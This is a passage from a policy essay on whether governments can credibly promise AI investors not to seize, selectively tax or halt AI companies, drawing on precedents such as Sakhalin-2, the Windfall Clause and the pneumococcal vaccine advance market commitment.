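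The calculation weakens only the promise not to stop the technology. It gives a government no reason to take the companies' profits, because a special tax does not make a model safer. A government might argue that it needs to own a dangerous company to run it more carefully, but in 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude than Anthropic did.

### A safety reason or a pretext

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, so new evidence of danger is likely to emerge after investors have spent their money. A government that ignored such evidence to keep a promise would be reckless. But when a government breaks its promise, investors cannot easily tell whether it has honestly changed its mind or is using the danger as an excuse.

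Opp notes that governments often justify a breach of contract by alleging tax fraud or environmental damage. Russia gave environmental reasons in 2006 when it took over Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project that Shell managed. Bostrom expects national security to be a similarly convenient reason for interfering with a successful AI company.

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a model will prove so dangerous that any government would halt it. They also see a 20% chance that the government is opportunistic and would halt even a safe model to demand shares in exchange for letting the company resume. The total chance of a halt is then 28%, and after a halt the odds are nearly two to one that the model was safe. An honest government that halts a dangerous model will therefore look opportunistic unless it can offer investors evidence beyond the halt itself.

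What a government does after restricting a technology on safety grounds is some evidence of its motives. Germany earned nothing from the reactors it closed, and few people could claim it closed them in order to take them over. Investors would have more reason for suspicion if a government declared an AI model too dangerous to sell and then ran the model itself.

### When the state no longer needs investors

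In Thomas and Worrall's repeated game, a government keeps its word because it wants more investment later. Advanced AI could remove that motive by making the government so rich or powerful that it no longer needs investors. In their numerical example, the discount factor is 7/8, and efficient investment requires at least 2/3. A yearly chance of roughly 24% that the state would never need investors again would push the discount factor below that minimum.

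*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It describes two obstacles that also affect a promise to investors. The power shift problem is that a penalty that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that the people in office may change, or may want different things once they hold so much power.

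This argument depends on AI giving a country a decisive and lasting advantage, which Patell and Guest doubt will necessarily happen. A government that might still need private money in ten years has reason to protect its reputation now. But investors who think such an advantage is possible will worry most about the case in which AI succeeds, where they expected to earn most of their money.

Technology companies have also relied on the state's inability to run their businesses. Opp attributes Bolivia's 2006 retreat from a full takeover of its gas industry to a lack of local expertise. An AI company has less of this protection, because a government with a copy of the model weights and enough chips could run the current model almost at once. It would still need researchers to build the next one. But AI systems already help develop their successors, and if they come to do most of that work, the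 government could manage without most of the company's staff.

A government can end up worse off if it is better able to profit from the technology by itself. With the values in Opp's illustration, a government that could earn just under 51% of the efficient profit by itself can collect about 81% of it from a private company. If it could earn slightly more by itself, no company would invest, and the government would get only about 51%. A government that wants private investment therefore has a reason not to keep its own copy of the weights, although its security agencies would probably want one.

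### Bills too large to pay and breaches nobody sees

A government could try to reassure investors by promising full compensation, but the sums might be too large. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, more than 1,300 times what the Judgment Fund paid for spent nuclear fuel in fiscal year 2025. If the government borrowed $14 trillion at 5% to buy out the whole industry, interest would cost $700 billion a year, or about $2,000 for each American. The $4.8 trillion benefit from removing a 0.1% risk would not help pay this bill, because safety brings in no revenue.

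The company's owners and the government would also disagree about what the company was worth. The owners would point to the share price before the halt, and the government would reply that investors had set that price expecting the company to sell a product that was too dangerous to sell. Share prices leave out most of the harm to other people. By the official figure, a 1% risk of extinction costs Americans $48 trillion, more than three times the estimated value of the industry.

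Even the date of the valuation would matter. If the law used the price on the day of the halt, officials could reduce the compensation by issuing warnings beforehand. If it used an earlier price, taxpayers would have to pay for value already lost because of real evidence of danger.

Secrecy makes it harder to enforce any of these promises. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and even Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Patell and Guest describe current rules that let the defence secretary limit information about some highly classified programmes to a few members and staff of congressional committees. A government could copy a company's weights under such a programme, and investors could not punish a breach they did not know about.

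A special tax or a ban on sales would be much harder to hide, because either would show up in the company's accounts. Secrecy therefore mainly allows the government to use the technology without paying. But it also hurts an honest government, which may be unable to publish the evidence that led it to halt a model.

### What still protects the companies

Governments have sometimes held back because they need AI companies to cooperate. According to the law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), President Trump postponed signing an order that would have asked companies to show the government certain models before release, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The newsletter also notes reports that Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had agreed to give the government early access anyway. Such agreements give a government less reason to seize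 anything.

This protection has limits, because officials may need the industry without needing any particular company in it. According to Cravath, Anthropic was the only AI developer whose models were available in the military's classified systems when the government moved against it in February 2026.

Competition gives a company some protection from being singled out for a halt. If five companies are building similar models, stopping one of them removes little of the danger, so a government that cites safety will find it hard to explain why it stopped only one. Competition gives no such protection if the government stops all five.

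A government might also hesitate to order a halt because researchers could leave for another country, which would reduce the safety gained. But they would need chips and a host country willing to let them continue, and China has already shown that a government can restrict departures. The threat to leave would matter less if AI systems did most of the research.

American courts would still enforce some promises much better than others.

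| Promise | What makes it harder to keep | What an investor could expect from an American court |
|---|---|---|
| Not to take ownership without paying | The state can run the technology and may not need investors again | Compensation, though the amount would be disputed |
| Not to tax AI companies selectively | The state may not need investors again, and profits could be enormous | Little, unless Congress made an unmistakable promise |
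| Not to stop the technology | A small reduction in risk can be worth trillions, and evidence can change | Probably nothing if the product is dangerous, unless a contract provides for payment |

### Whether to promise never to stop the technology

There is a good case that no government should ever promise not to stop AI. Future voters would have to accept a risk to their lives because an earlier government had wanted investment. Investors who believed the promise would have less reason to ask whether a company's products were safe. But investors would be right to doubt it, since no plausible penalty for breaking it would outweigh a serious risk of extinction, and the government would gain nothing from a promise they didn't believe.

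Most shareholders might not want such a promise. A halt that removed a 0.2% risk would be worth $28,400 to each American by the official figure, while Americans outside the richest 1% own, on average, at most about $19,000 of AI shares each. Many would gain from the halt even if they lost their whole investment. The main losers would be founders and others with most of their wealth in AI.

Investors can reply that the other two promises are worth little without this one, because the government could still charge for permission to sell, as it did with Nvidia's chips. Investors who fear arbitrary halts could also move their money to countries with weaker safety rules, which would be bad for everyone.

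That is a reason to limit how a government may use the power, which it can do without giving the power up. It could promise to present its evidence to an independent panel with security clearance. It could apply the same test to every company and let each halt lapse unless the panel agreed to renew it. Above all, it could promise not to demand money or shares for permission to resume, and not to run the halted model itself. The opportunist in the earlier example halted a safe model only because it hoped to get shares, so a government that could gain nothing from a false alarm would have less reason to raise one.

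Officials might still stop a company because they disliked its founder or wanted to help a competitor, and a panel can be wrong. But if the panel was too reluctant to halt a dangerous model, the mistake could be fatal, so the government would need to be able to act first and justify itself afterwards.

### Costs that only a promise-breaker pays

Patell and Guest explain why paying something up front is a poor way for a government to prove its good intentions. If an honest government gains 10 from being trusted, it would pay at most 10 to prove itself. An opportunist would gain the same 10, plus another 90 by seizing the companies later, so it would pay that much too, and investors couldn't use the payment to tell the two apart.

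A deposit that the government loses only if it breaks its promise works better. If the deposit is more than 90, an opportunistic government no longer gains by seizing the companies, while an honest government only goes without the money for a time. Patell and Guest call this a reducible cost and consider it one of the more promising options, though they admit that governments have little experience with it.

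They also identify three problems with such a deposit. If the government gets its money back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise. A deposit that is large today may be trivial once AI has made the economy much bigger. And a government with overwhelming military power might take the money back.

One suggestion for the first difficulty is that a government could keep AI chips in another country as a deposit, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. This resembles Bostrom's idea of putting data centres abroad. For the second difficulty, the deposit could grow with the economy. The third is only partly solvable, though the country holding the chips might be able to destroy them before losing control of them.

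Investors are easier to satisfy than the rival states that Patell and Guest consider. A country that fears for its survival may want near certainty, whereas an investor can accept a 10% risk if the price is low enough. Several weak assurances together might therefore be enough. But a deposit would have to be worth about $7 trillion to deter Sanders's levy, so deposits are practical only for much smaller promises.

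### Taxes and donations agreed in advance

The government could instead set a high tax from the start, which would leave less to take later. This could attract more investment than a lower rate that investors expect the government to raise. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5% chance of earning 10,000. Its expected return is 500, so even a 75% tax would leave investors with an expected 125. But if the government announced a 25% tax and investors thought it would raise the rate to 85% after a success, they would expect only 75 and would not invest.

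AI may suit such a tax because the possible profits are so large. Bostrom points out that if AI brought astronomical wealth, even a tiny share would satisfy almost any personal want. But the government would have to keep to the schedule through large changes in the economy. If AI replaced many workers, the government would collect less tax on wages and would need more from AI companies, whose rates it had promised not to raise.

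One way to prepare for this is to tie the rates to a company's share of the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) does this for voluntary donations. A company that signed the proposed clause would bind itself to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI for the benefit of humanity. The paper's rates are illustrative.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit within that band to give away |
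|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

At the time, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits would have exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%. O'Keefe and colleagues assume world output of $268 trillion in 2060. A company that earned $5 trillion that year would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

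They argue that signing could lower a company's risk of expropriation, since governments might hesitate to interfere with a company that had promised to share its gains, and other countries might object to such interference. A partial precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

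The protection would probably be weak. The clause binds the company, not governments, and O'Keefe and colleagues say it is not meant to stop a state from taxing the windfall. If the $488 billion were divided equally among everyone in the world, Americans would receive about 4% of it, or some $60 each at today's population. That would do little to weaken support for Sanders's levy, which was meant to pay them $1,000 each.

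The company's own promise is also time-inconsistent. A company gives up little by signing while enormous profits are unlikely, but once it expects them soon, it has good reason to refuse or, if it has already signed, to look for a way out. It might, for example, pay its profits to shareholders before the obligation takes effect. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, recommends adding duties of good faith and express bans on such conduct. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company this rich might be able to undermine the courts themselves.

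### The pneumococcal vaccine fund

Governments largely kept one promise to investors by setting money aside for a particular product. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe a $1.5 billion commitment, which they helped design, to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the money in 2007, and the scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international organisation that funds vaccines for poor countries.

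It was meant to solve a hold-up problem. Without it, buyers could wait until a company had paid for research and factories, then press the company to sell for little more than the cost of production.

The donors solved this by fixing the terms first. A manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a given number of doses at no more than $3.50 each, and received an extra payment on its early sales. Its share of the $1.5 billion fund was proportional to the share it committed to supply of the 200 million doses expected to be needed each year. A company that committed to 30 million doses a year could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If the fund had paid only a bonus per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and collected all the money slowly.

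Investors had more than the donors' goodwill to rely on. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, the World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, with a matching obligation to pay them out under the agreed terms. Some donors paid on a schedule, and others paid when the money was needed.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. By then the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the fund. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. This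 suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines can differ in many other ways.

The fund's success is also less relevant to risky research than it may seem. Faster research was one of the scheme's four objectives, according to the MSF Access Campaign (2020), which criticised the scheme, but suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends heavily on how far a product has progressed. An AI company that does not yet know what it will build could not sign the equivalent of a contract for a set number of doses.

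In June 2020, two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract, the donors moved the fund's remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 (Usher, 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). The manufacturers' existing contracts run until 2029, according to Gavi. Companies with contracts therefore kept their protection, while a company that had hoped to win some of the remaining money got nothing. The pandemic was a good reason to move the money, but a future AI emergency would be an equally good one.

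The vaccine promise was easier to keep than a promise to AI investors would be. The donors wanted as many doses as possible and had no use for the factories. The whole fund also amounted to only about one ten-thousandth of the AI industry's estimated value.

### Paying for a halt

A government could use money set aside this way to compensate AI companies if it had to stop them. Shareholders would then have less reason to fight a halt. Compensation could also help the government learn about dangers sooner, because a company that expects to lose everything by reporting an alarming test result has a strong reason to play it down.

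But compensation also encourages people to build things that the government will have to stop. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 30% chance of proving safe, in which case it is worth 250. Otherwise the government halts it. Without compensation, the expected return is only 75, so nobody builds it. That is a good outcome, because the project will probably be dangerous. If the government promises to refund the full cost after a halt, the expected return rises to 145 and investors go ahead. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's example, people build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them from floods.

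A smaller refund would avoid this. In the example, the project remains unattractive if the government refunds less than about 36% of its cost. The right figure would vary by project, and officials would not know the odds in advance. Officials could also refuse to pay companies that had hidden evidence or broken safety rules, so that only careful investors had any protection.

For a temporary halt, the government could pay the cost of keeping staff and data centres ready, which would be much less than the profits lost through the delay. Following the example of the vaccine fund, it could tie the money to something officials can check. A company might receive payments only while inspectors confirmed that it had stopped training its model and locked away the weights.

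Reactor owners already share the cost of a large nuclear accident, and AI companies could similarly contribute to a fund to cover losses from a halt. They would have to pay in advance, because a general halt would cut off all their incomes at once. Contributing 1% of the industry's estimated value would raise about $140 billion. That would cover only a small part of shareholders' losses, but it might pay for a pause of some months. The companies would need signed contracts to stop a later government from spending the money on something else.
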